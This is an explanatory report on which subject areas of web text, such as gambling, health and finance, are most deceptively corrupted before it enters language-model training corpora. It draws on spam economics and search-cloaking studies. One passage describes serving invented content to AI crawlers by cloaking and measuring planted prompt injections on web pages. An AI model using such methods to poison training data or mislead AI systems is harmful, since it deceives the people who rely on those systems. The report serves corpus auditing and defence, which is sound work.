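# Predicting which knowledge domains are most adversarially corrupted in web training data

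## What adversarial corruption is, and how web text becomes training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of the corpus usually comes from the public web, where some authors write pages to mislead search engines, customers, voters or, more recently, language models.

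Researchers have studied deceptive web pages since the early 2000s, mainly because such pages spoil search results. Their presence in training data is a newer concern. Nobody can read billions of pages, but if deception is concentrated in certain knowledge domains (subject areas such as health or finance), and those domains are predictable, people who build or check a corpus can start there. Money is the obvious candidate for a predictor, but whether it works depends partly on how deceptive people are in each domain and partly on what happens to a page on its way into a corpus.

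### From web page to corpus

Collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets*, crawling at scale takes considerable resources and expertise, so many corpus builders start instead from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2007. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites), including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The archive covers blogs, forums and their comments, but Google notes on its security blog that the archive lacks most social media.

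Three corpora made from this archive appear often in the research. C4, one of the first large ones, draws on a single 2019 crawl and holds about 172 billion tokens. Hugging Face's FineWeb draws on 96 crawls and holds 15 trillion. Dolma (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, *Dolma*, 2024) holds three trillion tokens and adds scientific papers, computer code, Reddit posts, books and Wikipedia to the web pages. The Allen Institute for AI, which built Dolma, has since built a successor, Dolma 3, for its Olmo 3 models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives document counts for nearly every step of the processing, so readers can trace what happens to the web pages.

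A crawler saves a page's raw code, which mixes the article with menus, scripts and formatting marks. Text extraction then pulls out the readable part. When Penedo and colleagues trained two sets of otherwise identical small models on differently extracted text, the models whose text had less menu text and boilerplate did clearly better. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls.

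The team then used simple rules to discard most of these. They removed pages from websites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages containing common spam phrases, and pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, highly repetitive or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

The next step was to remove duplicates, because the same page turns up in many crawls and on many websites. Deleting exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near copies cut it to 9.8 billion. Deleting repeated passages inside documents then left 9.7 billion. Other builders order these steps differently. Removing more duplicates does not always improve the data, and it will not clear out spam by itself. Penedo and colleagues at first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls at once. When they checked a crawl from 2013, the tenth that survived was worse than the nine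 tenths they had deleted, with more advertisements and more incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years, so their older captures count as copies of newer ones, while junk pages disappear and leave only a single capture.

A quality filter scores the remaining documents and discards those below a threshold. In Olmo 3, the scoring program was trained on two sets of examples, one of helpful answers and conversations and one of ordinary web text, and it gives higher scores to pages that resemble the first set. The filter does not check whether a page is true. Soldaini and colleagues object to the name "quality filter" because, they argue, such filters select text by "inherently ideological" criteria.

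The last step is mixing, or deciding how much of each kind of text to train the model on. The Olmo team sorted its web documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. It trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to choose the mixture predicted to do best on a set of test tasks. That mixture gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software. The team included documents from the best tiers up to seven times and dropped those from the worst tiers. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the starting number.

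### What counts as adversarial corruption

Adversarial corruption is text that somebody places on the web with the intent to mislead a search engine, a reader or a model. A clear example is a page written by a supplement seller in which an invented doctor recommends a herbal capsule in place of insulin. Several similar kinds of unwanted text call for different remedies.

Honest error and low quality are both different from adversarial corruption. A nurse's blog may repeat dosing advice that has since changed. That could do as much harm as the seller's page, but the nurse won't rewrite the blog to get past a filter, while the seller might rewrite theirs. Low-quality text includes pages damaged by extraction, such as a clinic's page reduced to opening hours, menu labels and half sentences. A model learns little from such a page, but it doesn't mislead anyone.

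Offensive text can also be free of deception, such as a forum post abusing people for their weight. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched 5.8 million Common Crawl pages for hate speech and sexual content. Their three hate-speech detectors flagged between 4% and 6.4% of the pages. They then ranked the pages by how closely their language resembled high-quality text such as Wikipedia, a common filtering method. The top third contained much less sexual content than the whole sample but about as much hate speech. A filter that removes one kind of bad text may remove little of another, which is a good reason to keep the categories separate.

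Text that is one-sided but true is the hardest to classify. A patients' charity campaigning for earlier cancer screening might give accurate figures for lives saved and none for false alarms, which is advocacy. A clinic that sells the scans is being deceptive if it leaves out the false-alarm figures so that worried readers will book a scan, even though every sentence on its page is correct.

A page's text does not show its author's purpose, so people who label pages have to infer it from signs, and any measured corruption rate depends on their judgements. For a paper on spam detection in the *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (Davison, Najork and Converse, 2006), Luca Becchetti and colleagues decided borderline cases by weighing the effort an author seemed to have spent on good content against the effort spent on ranking high in search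 engines. They still labelled 3% of the websites in their sample "suspicious", including online casinos and sellers of medicines without prescription.

### Readers, search engines and models

Human readers are the oldest target. Sellers of false cures advertised in newspapers long before the web, and their successors write web pages. Models are now trained on these pages too, though their authors may never have had models in mind.

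Web spam, meaning pages made to rank higher in search results than their content deserves, appeared almost as soon as search engines did. Spammers are after rankings, but crawlers collecting text to train language models also pick up their pages. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) is the standard account. Its March 2004 draft gives an example from health. A search for "kaiser pharmacy" should have led to the pharmacies of Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, but seven of the top ten results were unrelated to them, and the first sent users on to sellers of cheap diet drugs.

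Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide spamming methods into boosting, which raises a page's rank, and hiding, which conceals the boosting. The simplest form of boosting is keyword stuffing, which means repeating words that people search for. It worked because search engines scored a page's relevance by multiplying how frequent a word is on the page by how rare it is elsewhere. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, a frequency of 0.2, and occurs in 4 of the 40 documents in the collection, a rarity of 10, so the page scores 2 for that word. Adding "apple" six more times raises the score to 3.3 without giving the reader any new information.

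Because plain repetition is easy to detect, spammers also insert search terms into copied news articles or combine sentences from several sources into a new page. These pages look more like ordinary prose, so a filter that counts repeated words is less likely to catch them. Spam appears even in collections of academic documents, and the Olmo team discarded PDFs in which spam and search-optimisation keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words.

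Spammers can also boost a page with links, since search engines treat a page as important when other important pages link to it. A link farm is a set of pages that link to one another or to a target page to make it look important. Spammers also get links from outside the farm by posting them in blog comments, buying expired web addresses that older pages still link to, or hiding links in useful material, such as copies of software manuals.

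Cloaking is a hiding method in which a website shows a search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors see, such as keyword-stuffed text instead of a shop. This is possible because a web server can often tell a crawler from a person's browser by its network address or the name it sends. Common Crawl's crawler also sends its own name, so the owner of a cloaked website can choose which version enters the archive.

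Models are the newest target, and cloaking already works on them too. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the company SPLX demonstrated this by using a one-line check of the visitor's name to serve invented content to AI crawlers, and AI systems repeated the content as fact. Ordinary businesses also have reasons to write for models. In 2025 Common Crawl ran a blog post telling them that presence in training data now matters as much as search rankings once did. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems repeat or recommend it. Much of it is harmless, but it becomes corruption when the content is meant to mislead.

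Researchers have found little web text aimed at models so far. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions planted for AI systems and confirmed 15,300 of them on 11,700 pages, or about one address in 100,000. Some 70% were in parts of the page code that browsers never display, and text extraction would probably discard much of that. Google ran a similar search on Common Crawl and, according to SecurityWeek, found pranks, search optimisation, helpful guidance and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with some malicious attacks. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files that websites provide for AI systems, only a few of which contained planted instructions.

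These searches can find instructions to a machine, which have a recognisable form. They miss text like a false product review written for models to learn from, because it looks like any other review, so the counts are poor evidence of how common such text is.

### Does profit predict the corruption rate?

The corruption rate of a knowledge domain is the share of its documents in a corpus that are adversarially corrupted. We might expect this rate to be higher where deception is more profitable. Becchetti and colleagues note that a large fraction of visits to a website come from search engines and that most users click on the first few results, so people can make money by manipulating the list. To find spam for their sample, they looked for website names containing words such as "mortgage", "casino" and "cheap".

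Profitable subjects may not have the highest corruption rates, however. The rate is the share of a domain's text that is corrupted, and profitable subjects also attract honest publishers, such as banks and hospitals, that write many pages. A domain could therefore hold more spam than any other and still have a modest rate. Filters may then remove the commercial spam but miss subtler corruption. Some deception, especially in politics, is also not meant to sell anything.

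### Documents, tokens and claims

The ranking of domains also depends on the unit counted. Dolma contains 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, and only 56,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. But the books contain more tokens, 6.0 billion compared with 4.3 billion, because the average book is about 150 times as long as the average Wikipedia or Wikibooks document. The unit also affects measures of spam. In the sample that Becchetti and colleagues labelled, which they deliberately weighted towards spam, 16% of the websites were spam but only 6% of the pages.

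An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Two domains have 1,000 documents each, and every honest document has 1,000 tokens and makes ten claims. The health domain contains 100 corrupted pages, each a 300-token list of 20 false cures. The finance domain contains 60 corrupted pages, each a 3,000-token review that makes 29 true claims and one false claim, that a worthless fund is safe.

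| Share that is corrupted | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10% | 6% |
| Tokens | 3% | 16% |
| Claims | 18% | 0.5% |

Health has a higher corruption rate than finance when measured by documents and a much higher one by claims, but finance's rate is five times as high as health's by tokens. The share of tokens is closest to what the model is trained on, and mixing can shift it further, since a corrupted page placed in a top quality tier may appear several times. The share of claims is closest to what a user might later see in the model's output, but measuring it requires checking every statement. A labeller can judge a whole document in a minute or two, which is the main argument for defining the corruption rate by documents.

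## Estimating how much deception pays in a knowledge domain

To test whether money predicts corruption, researchers need to estimate how much deception pays in each knowledge domain. They should make this estimate, the incentive score, before they look at the corpus, so that what they find there doesn't influence it. A sensible starting point is the calculation a spammer might make before building a website.

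### The spammer's calculation

Over a year, the expected profit from a deceptive website is roughly:

*expected profit = (visits × share who buy × revenue per sale × chance of staying listed) − production cost − expected penalty*

Revenue per sale is what the website's owner keeps from each sale, which for many owners is a commission for sending buyers to someone else's shop. The chance of staying listed is the chance that search engines leave the website in their results. This is a slight simplification, because a website that is later removed will already have earned something. The expected penalty is the size of any fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

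*Fashion Crimes* (Moore, Leontiadis and Christin, 2011) estimates a website's visits by multiplying the number of searches for a phrase by the chance that a user clicks on a result at the website's rank. The click rates came from an earlier experiment, in which 43% of users clicked on the first result, 17% clicked on the second and almost nobody went past the first page. The paper applied this method to 629 websites that consisted mostly of advertisements and targeted suddenly popular searches. These sites received an estimated 39 million visits in nine months, or about 6,900 a month each.

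The table applies the formula to two invented websites, using invented numbers. One reviews a slimming capsule that does nothing. The other is about identifying mosses and recommends a hand lens that its author has never used.

| Invented example, per year | Slimming capsule | Mosses |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who buy | 1% | 1% |
| Commission per sale | $40 | $1 |
| Chance of staying listed | 50% | 80% |
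| Expected income | $2,000 | $80 |
| Production cost | $600 | $600 |
| Expected penalty | $100 | $0 |
| Expected profit | $1,300 | −$520 |

The two websites have the same number of visitors and buyers. The slimming website makes much more money, even though search engines are more likely to remove it, because its commission is 40 times as high. It would remain profitable until its chance of staying listed fell below 17.5%. As Becchetti and colleagues point out in the 2006 workshop volume edited by Davison and colleagues, a search engine only has to catch enough spam pages to make spamming unprofitable.

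### What spammers have earned and spent

The share who buy is hard to measure because spammers don't publish their sales figures. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured it for email by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Storm's owners sent instructions to these computers through relays. The researchers ran eight relays and changed the links in the emails so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy took no payments, so the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale.

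In 26 days, 348 million pharmacy emails led to 10,522 visits and 28 sales worth $2,731.88. That is one sale for every 12 million emails, or one for every 376 visits. All but one of the sales were of "male enhancement" products. These figures exclude a great deal of automated traffic. Crawlers made 87% of the page requests to the pharmacy, so an estimate of a spam website's income based on raw traffic could easily be too high.

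Spam senders for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a campaign of this size would have cost over $25,000, about ten times its revenue. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and didn't pay this fee. The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of the network, and scaling up gives an estimated revenue of about $7,000 a day for the whole campaign. They warn against using their conversion rate in other settings. The rate for a web page could probably be higher, because people who search for a product already want it, unlike most people who receive spam.

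Leaked business records provide better evidence on web pages. Most online sellers of unlicensed drugs work through affiliate programmes. The programme runs the shop, takes payments and ships the pills, while independent advertisers called affiliates find customers and earn a commission on each sale. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analyses records from three of these programmes, which leaked during a feud between their owners. The records cover more than $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010. They appear genuine, partly because the researchers found in them every order they had previously placed with the three programmes.

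Affiliates of one programme, GlavMed, mostly found customers through search engines, so they resemble the people whose pages end up in a corpus. GlavMed's revenue was about $116 per order, and affiliates typically kept 30–40% of a sale. Half of its affiliates earned less than $292 a year, before their own costs. Across the three programmes, the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of the revenue. The highest earner made $4.6 million by advertising on the web instead of by email.

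These uneven earnings matter because a page doesn't have to make money to enter a corpus. Crawlers can collect the pages of hundreds of affiliates who never ranked well and earned almost nothing. The amount of deceptive text in a domain may therefore depend more on what newcomers hope to earn than on what a typical spammer earns.

The leaked records also show that RX-Promotion, another of the programmes, took in $7.8 million over seven months in 2010. Affiliates received 38% of this, and the owners kept 16% as profit. Web addresses and servers together cost just over 2%, and fines cost 1.4%. Fines were a minor expense in most months, but when RX-Promotion lost its means of taking payments for controlled drugs, it lost revenue, paid large fines and made a loss in at least one month.

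Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected nearly a billion links from spam emails over three months in 2010, visited the websites and traced those selling drugs, counterfeit software and imitation luxury goods to 45 programmes or shop brands. They then tried to make 120 purchases to find out which banks took the money. Spammers could cheaply replace most of what they needed. Many web addresses cost under $1 when bought in bulk, and hosting that resisted complaints started at $30 a month. Banks were much harder to replace, and three handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

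Hiding spam from search engines can cost more. For *Cloak of Visibility*, Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues bought ten packages of cloaking software on underground forums for $167 to $13,188 each. A spammer can spread that cost over many websites, but buying the software makes little sense for someone who expects to earn $292 a year.

The income figures are from 2007 to 2010 and mostly concern pharmacies. They are good evidence of how the business works, but weaker evidence of what deception pays today or in other domains.

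### Measuring the incentive

Leaked financial records are not available for every knowledge domain, so an incentive score has to use figures that are easier to get. The main candidates are the price of an advertising click, affiliate commissions and fraud losses.

Search engines auction the advertising places beside their results. Kumar Chellapilla and David Chickering of Microsoft, in the volume edited by Davison and colleagues, explain that an advertiser usually pays only when a user clicks, and pays the next-highest bidder's price. A sensible advertiser bids no more than a click is worth, which is the share of visitors who buy multiplied by the profit on a sale. Click price therefore combines two terms of the formula in one number that anyone can look up. Chellapilla and Chickering tested how cloaking relates to a similar measure, monetizability, which is the total advertising revenue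 from a search query over a given period and so also reflects how many people click.

Moore and colleagues collected click prices for suddenly popular searches in 2010 and 2011. The average was $1.26 in finance and insurance, $0.85 in health, $0.40 in science and $0.32 in games. This order is plausible, but it has problems as a predictor of corruption. Broad averages hide large differences, since health includes searches for both hay fever and slimming pills. High prices also attract honest businesses, which compete with spammers for the top results. That may be why Moore and colleagues found fewer ad-filled pages among the results for more expensive searches.

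Click price is clearest in its failure to measure the incentive to deceive where advertisers can't lawfully or freely bid. Large advertising networks generally refuse advertisements for pornography and unlicensed pharmacies, and they accept gambling advertisements only from approved operators in certain countries. With few or no bidders, the price is low or doesn't exist, however much sellers would pay for customers. A ban can even strengthen the incentive to spam, because sellers who can't advertise beside the search results have more reason to manipulate the results themselves. Becchetti and colleagues call illegal gambling, prescription-free drugs and pornography "usual customers of link farms". An incentive score based only on click price could rank these subjects near the bottom.

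Affiliate commission works better there, because it measures what the person writing the page receives. But a high percentage can just compensate for high risk, and earnings also depend on the size and number of sales. Ranking products by commission percentage can also put them in the wrong order. RX-Promotion typically paid 10 percentage points less commission on controlled drugs, so an affiliate might receive 40% on Viagra and only 30% on oxycodone, an addictive painkiller. The lower percentage doesn't mean that selling painkillers was less lucrative.

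Consumer agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission publish yearly totals of reported fraud losses, divided by type of fraud. These figures are useful for fake investments, where victims often lose large sums and know it. They are less useful in health, since someone who buys a supplement that doesn't work may never realise it or bother to complain. The totals also include many frauds that begin with a phone call or a private message and leave no text on the public web.

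Estimates from outside a criminal business can be far from the truth. Before Kanich and colleagues made their measurements, Joshua Corman of IBM had put the income from Storm's spam at "millions and millions of dollars every day". Their figure for the pharmacy campaign was $7,000. McCoy and colleagues mention two research estimates of online drug orders, one of about 86,000 a month for seven leading programmes and one of over 640,000. It therefore seems safer to sort domains into broad bands than to give them precise scores. Click price is a reasonable basis for finance and lawful health products, and commission is better for gambling, pornography and unlicensed drugs. Fraud losses are best used to check the estimate for finance.

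### Why equal profits can mean unequal corruption

Two domains could offer spammers the same profit and still have different corruption rates, partly because some claims are harder to check than others. Buyers can inspect an imitation watch when it arrives, but people who take a capsule for "heart health" may never find out whether it worked, because they don't know how healthy they would have been without it. Sellers of such products can keep their customers for longer and face fewer complaints. Researchers will also miss some of the deception in hard-to-check claims when they label pages, so a domain with a high corruption rate could have a low measured one.

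Enforcement also differs between domains. Financial regulators can fine or ban people who sell investments without a licence, while Levchenko and colleagues note that herbal products receive weaker oversight than other spam-advertised goods. Most of the herbal products they bought came from within the United States, while nearly all the pharmaceutical tablets came from India. Spammers can also avoid enforcement by operating abroad. GlavMed and its sister programme operated from Russia, but 97% of their orders came from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia, whose regulators had little power over the owners. Pressure on banks and card networks can cross borders more easily, but it only works against people who take card payments, so it is much less of a threat to websites funded by advertisements or political sponsors.

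Language models can write a new article for a few cents. Spammers were already saving money on writers in 2010. Some of the ad-filled websites that Moore and colleagues examined displayed snippets taken from search engines, and others copied a paragraph and used a program to change it slightly. If language models cut the production cost in the invented example from $600 to $30, the slimming website's profit rises from $1,300 to $1,870, and the moss website goes from a loss of $520 to a profit of $50. Somebody who built 500 websites like the moss one, on different hobbies, would make $25,000 a year. Cheap text could therefore make the biggest difference in subjects that spammers used to ignore, and a forecast based on older spam would miss this.

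Some people also deceive for reasons other than money. Suppose a government pays $50,000 for 500 misleading articles about a neighbouring country. The articles sell nothing, so the formula gives a loss of $50,000, but the government may be happy with the result. To cover this case, the formula would need the value that the government places on persuading each reader, which outsiders can't observe. Chellapilla and Chickering, who studied commercial searches in 2006, believed that non-monetary motives for web spam were secondary and less widespread, but they didn't measure this. They may be right about web spam as a whole but wrong about politics.

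### A forecast by domain

The scorecard below is this report's own forecast, which can be checked against later evidence. It ranks seven domains by the expected share of documents that are corrupted in unfiltered web crawls. Filtering could change the order, since corpus builders remove many adult websites before training. Astronomy and botany serve as controls because deception should pay little there. The ranking is a judgement based on all the factors together, because there is no good evidence for how to weight them.

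| Domain | Money to be made | Other payoffs | Claims hard to check | Weak enforcement | Help from cheap text | Honest text | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | High | Low | Medium | High | High | Little | 1: very high |
| Pornography | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Little | 2: high |
| Health | High | Low | High | Medium | High | Plenty | 3: fairly high |
| Finance | High | Low | Medium | Low | High | Plenty | 4: medium |
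| Politics | Low | High | High | High | High | Plenty | 5: medium |
| Botany | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium | Plenty | 6: low |
| Astronomy | Low | Low | Low | High | Medium | Plenty | 7: low |

Gambling comes first because it combines a strong incentive with relatively few honest pages to dilute the spam. Pornography is second, mainly because it also has few honest pages. These two rows are the least certain because Levchenko and colleagues excluded both subjects from their study, though both were popular with spammers. Health ranks above finance because its claims are harder to check and its regulators are weaker, at least for supplements.

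Politics could have ranked higher, but it includes a huge volume of ordinary news, and a few governments and campaigns probably produce fewer pages than thousands of affiliates. Botany ranks slightly above astronomy because some pages about plants also sell herbal remedies. Nobody polices false statements in either of these control domains, but this should matter little while few people have a reason to make them.

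The forecast fails if either control turns out to be about as corrupt as health or finance. It can be compared with a different forecast based on click price alone. In the figures from Moore and colleagues, clicks cost the most in finance, followed by health, while news ($0.39) and science ($0.40) are almost equal, so by this measure politics should be no more corrupt than astronomy.

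## Does profit predict spam? Tests from search research

The scorecard assumes that people deceive more where deception is more profitable. The best evidence on this comes from search engine research, because researchers can count the spam in search results and find out how much advertisers pay to appear beside them. These counts differ from corruption rates, since the search engine has already removed some spam and ranked the rest. But search is a sensible place to test the incentive, because most web spammers want a high rank.

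### Popular searches and lucrative searches

The closest thing to a direct test is in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, a paper by Chellapilla and Chickering in the 2006 workshop volume edited by Davison and colleagues. They took two lists of 5,000 queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, MSN Search. One list contained the queries people typed most often over a month, and the other contained those that earned the most advertising revenue in a single day. For each query, they collected the top 200 results from Google, MSN Search and Ask.com. This gave 1.49 million unique web addresses for the popular queries and 1.28 million for the lucrative ones.

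They then looked for cloaking by requesting each page twice, once under the name of Microsoft's crawler and once under the name of an ordinary browser. For 70–75% of the addresses the two copies were identical, and for about another 14% they contained the same words. The remaining 12% or so were harder to judge, because a news page can change between two visits without deceiving anybody. The researchers therefore fetched these pages twice more, again under both names, and calculated a score:

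*cloaking score = difference between the crawler's copy and the browser's copy ÷ difference between two copies fetched under the same name*

The difference between two copies is the share of their words that they don't have in common. Chellapilla and Chickering cautiously divided the smaller of the two differences between crawler and browser copies by the larger of the two differences between copies fetched under the same name. If the crawler's copy of a page differs from the browser's by 60%, but two visits under the same name differ by only 5%, the page scores 12, which suggests cloaking. A news page that changes by 20% at every visit, whether from a crawler or a browser, scores 1.

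Finally, they took 2,000 of the flagged pages from each group and labelled them by hand as spam or not. They chose to flag every page that scored above zero, because a stricter threshold missed a lot of spam without making the flags much more accurate.

| | Popular queries | Lucrative queries |
|---|---|---|
| Results flagged as possible cloaking | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Flagged pages that were spam | 73.1% | 98.5% |
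| Results that were cloaking spam | 5.99% | 9.66% |

Lucrative queries therefore returned about 1.6 times as much cloaking spam as popular ones. Chance in the labelling can't explain this gap, because with 2,000 labels in each group the margin of error is only about two percentage points. But the gap was 1.2-fold before labelling, so most of it depends on human judgements of which flagged pages were spam. The labellers could see what each page was about, and a page offering cheap loans may look more like spam than a celebrity page that behaves the same way. Popular searches may also lead to more news and entertainment pages, which change often and cause false alarms.

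The design probably made the measured gap too small. The lists had 826 queries in common, about 17% of each. If these queries had the same amount of spam in both lists, the gap between the remaining queries would be about 4.4 percentage points instead of 3.7. A query's revenue depends partly on how many people search for it, so the lucrative list favours popular queries, and many popular queries must earn a fair amount too. Queries that earn nothing would have made a better comparison, but neither list contained any. Chellapilla and Chickering used the revenue figures only to choose the list, so they didn't test whether spam increases steadily with revenue.

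The gap could also be too large because search engines sometimes remove spam by hand, and they are most likely to do this for their most popular queries. Chellapilla and Chickering thought the effect would be small, since staff would mostly clean up the first 10 or 20 results and the study covered 200.

They also found that the 100 most heavily cloaked queries in a list, or 2% of it, had on average ten times as much cloaking as the rest. This is useful for targeting spam in a search engine, but it isn't evidence that profit predicts spam. They had sorted the queries by the amount of cloaking, so the top 100 would have more than the rest whatever the cause.

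### Misspelled addresses

Typosquatting offers a test that doesn't depend on search rankings. Typosquatters register misspelled versions of popular web addresses to catch people who mistype them. In *Measuring the Perpetrators and Funders of Typosquatting*, Moore and Edelman (2010) estimated that 3,264 popular .com websites had about 938,000 such addresses, or roughly 280 each. Of those they could classify, nearly 80% showed ads that paid the address's owner for each click.

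Moore and Edelman had subject categories, such as shopping or science, for 1,075 of the popular websites. They used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how many misspellings each category attracted after allowing for the popularity of its websites. The average shopping website had 143 more misspelled versions than the average science website. Among the 15 categories they compared with click prices, those with higher prices tended to have more misspellings by these estimates. They did not find that hard-to-spell names attracted more typosquatters, though they had first suspected this.

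This supports the idea that money attracts deception, though the evidence is thin. Moore and Edelman plotted the relationship but didn't measure its strength, and with only 15 categories, one or two unusual ones could make a big difference. A few large operators may also have produced much of the pattern, since five advertising accounts covered 63% of the misspelled addresses with Google ads. Edelman discloses that he was a lawyer in a case against Google over this kind of advertising. The finding also concerns registered addresses, and most of their pages probably contain too little text to matter much in a corpus.

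### When higher prices go with less spam

Moore and colleagues found the opposite relationship in their study of trending searches. They searched Google and Yahoo every four hours and looked for the ad-filled websites already described and for websites that spread malware (harmful software). Both were more common where clicks were cheap. Malware turned up in the results for 30% of terms with a click price under 10 cents, but for 8.8% of terms with a price above $1.

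Less popular terms also had more abuse, and they tend to have lower prices, so Moore and colleagues used regression to separate the two effects. With popularity held constant, each extra dollar in the click price was associated with a 40% fall in the odds of finding malware. This is not very surprising, because people who spread malware earn nothing from advertising. For ad-filled websites, each extra dollar was associated with a fall of about 13% from the average rate, after controlling for popularity and subject. This is harder to explain, because the owners of these websites earn more from expensive clicks.

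Across the paper's 27 subject categories, those with higher average click prices also tended to have a smaller share of terms with ad-filled results. The correlation was about −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Ad-filled websites appeared for 45% of trending terms in both science and news, compared with 30% in finance and insurance and 28% in health.

The competition from honest businesses described earlier may explain this, and Moore and colleagues suggest that search engines may also remove spam more effectively from the results for expensive terms. Competition could also reconcile their result with the one on typosquatting. Typosquatters have a misspelled address to themselves, so a higher price raises their income. A spammer targeting searches for "car insurance" has to outrank insurers and comparison websites that want the same visitors and have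 much more to spend.

The result may also be partly due to how the researchers identified ad-filled websites. They only considered websites that appeared in the results for at least 20 trending terms, which ruled out more than 96% of the websites they had collected. This makes sense for finding spammers who chase every trend, but it would miss a spammer who wrote only about mortgages. Click price is also a poor measure of the incentive for terms that are only briefly popular. Many of these terms had the minimum estimated price of five cents, presumably because advertisers had not had time to bid on them. To estimate what the websites earned, Moore and colleagues instead used prices for established search terms, which averaged $0.97. If the owners could expect similar advertising income from most trends, they had little reason to prefer the ones with high prices.

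The study also happened to cover a large change in enforcement. In February 2011, Google changed its ranking method to demote low-quality websites. Ad-filled websites' share of its top ten results for trending terms fell from 3.1% before the change to 0.47% about a month later. Click prices are unlikely to have changed much in that time, so Google's action probably had a far larger effect than any price difference the study measured. But Yahoo's rate also fell, from 2.0% to 0.56%, and the researchers couldn't say why. Some of the fall at Google may therefore have had another cause, such as spammers giving up on these websites.

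### Drug searches

*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) reports the largest difference between lucrative and ordinary searches. Over five months, the researchers checked the top 100 results for trending terms, which they updated every four hours, and for a fixed list of 230 drug searches. On Google, about 1.1% of results for trending terms were cloaked, compared with 9.4% for drugs. The rates were 0.8% and 7.7% on Yahoo, and 0.25% and 4.0% on Bing.

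The groups differ in more than profit, so a gap of eightfold or more is weaker evidence for profit as a predictor than it looks. People search for the same drugs year after year, which gives spammers time to push their pages up the rankings, while a trending term may be forgotten within days. Spam also lasted longer in the drug results. Within two days, 45% of the cloaked pages had disappeared from Google's results for trending terms, compared with only 30% for drugs. Wang, Savage and Voelker also took many of their drug terms from online pharmacies that advertised through spam, so they already had reason to expect spam in those results.

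Cloaking also varied widely within the drug group. On Google, cloaked pages made up 61% of the results for "viagra 50mg canada" but only 7% of those for "tramadol 50mg", the median search. A subject label such as "health", or even "drugs", hides most of this variation. Somebody who adds "canada" is probably looking for a foreign pharmacy and ready to buy, so the share of visitors who buy, which is part of the profit formula, may matter more here than the subject.

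Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011), in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, found even more spam in a different set of drug searches. They collected results for 218 queries every day for nine months. About a third of the results were hacked websites that redirected visitors to online pharmacies. They estimated that 0.3% to 3% of searches led to a sale, which suggests that search spam can sell drugs better than the email campaign Kanich and colleagues measured, where one visit in 376 led to a sale.

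Hacked websites make it harder to predict corruption by subject. If a spammer breaks into a school's website and adds a page about cheap painkillers, corpus builders who sort whole websites into knowledge domains would count that health spam under education. They would get a more accurate count by classifying each page separately.

### Searches chosen for their risk

*Spam Double-Funnel* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2007) is a rare comparison of spam across several subjects. It covers redirection spam, in which a page sends the visitor's browser to a website that a spammer controls or loads advertisements from that website. To find which subjects spammers preferred, the researchers started with known spam pages and looked for blogs and forums where spammers had posted links to them. They collected more than a million different keywords from those blogs and forums and ranked them by how often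 they appeared. Of the top 100 keywords, 74 were about drugs, 16 about ringtones and 10 about gambling.

The researchers wanted more variety, so they took 100 keywords from each of ten prominent categories on the list. They then checked the top 50 results for each keyword on three search engines.

| Category | Results that were redirection spam |
|---|---|
| Drugs | 30.8% |
| Ringtones | 27.5% |
| Pornography and adult dating | 14.2% |
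| Music | 9.7% |
| Gambling | 8.9% |
| Travel | 7.8% |
| Accessories, such as watches and handbags | 7.6% |
| Furniture | 3.9% |
| Cars | 3.3% |
| Money, such as insurance and mortgages | 2.7% |

The figure for money is surprisingly low, given that finance and insurance had the most expensive clicks of all 27 categories in the prices that Moore and colleagues collected a few years later. Banks and insurers can advertise freely, so the advertising bans discussed earlier may explain part of the gap between money and drugs. Gambling had less than a third as much spam as drugs, which is evidence against putting it at the top of the scorecard. However, the figures cover only one kind of spam, and the true rates were probably higher because some spam pages had stopped working by the time of the check.

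These figures can help to rank the ten categories, but they can't show that spammers prefer lucrative subjects in general. Wang and colleagues included only subjects that spammers were already known to target, with no equivalent of botany or astronomy. Suppose 12% of the search results for designer handbags are spam. Risk would predict spam well if the figure for pruning apple trees were 2%, but not at all if it were also 12%. A study of handbags alone couldn't distinguish these cases.

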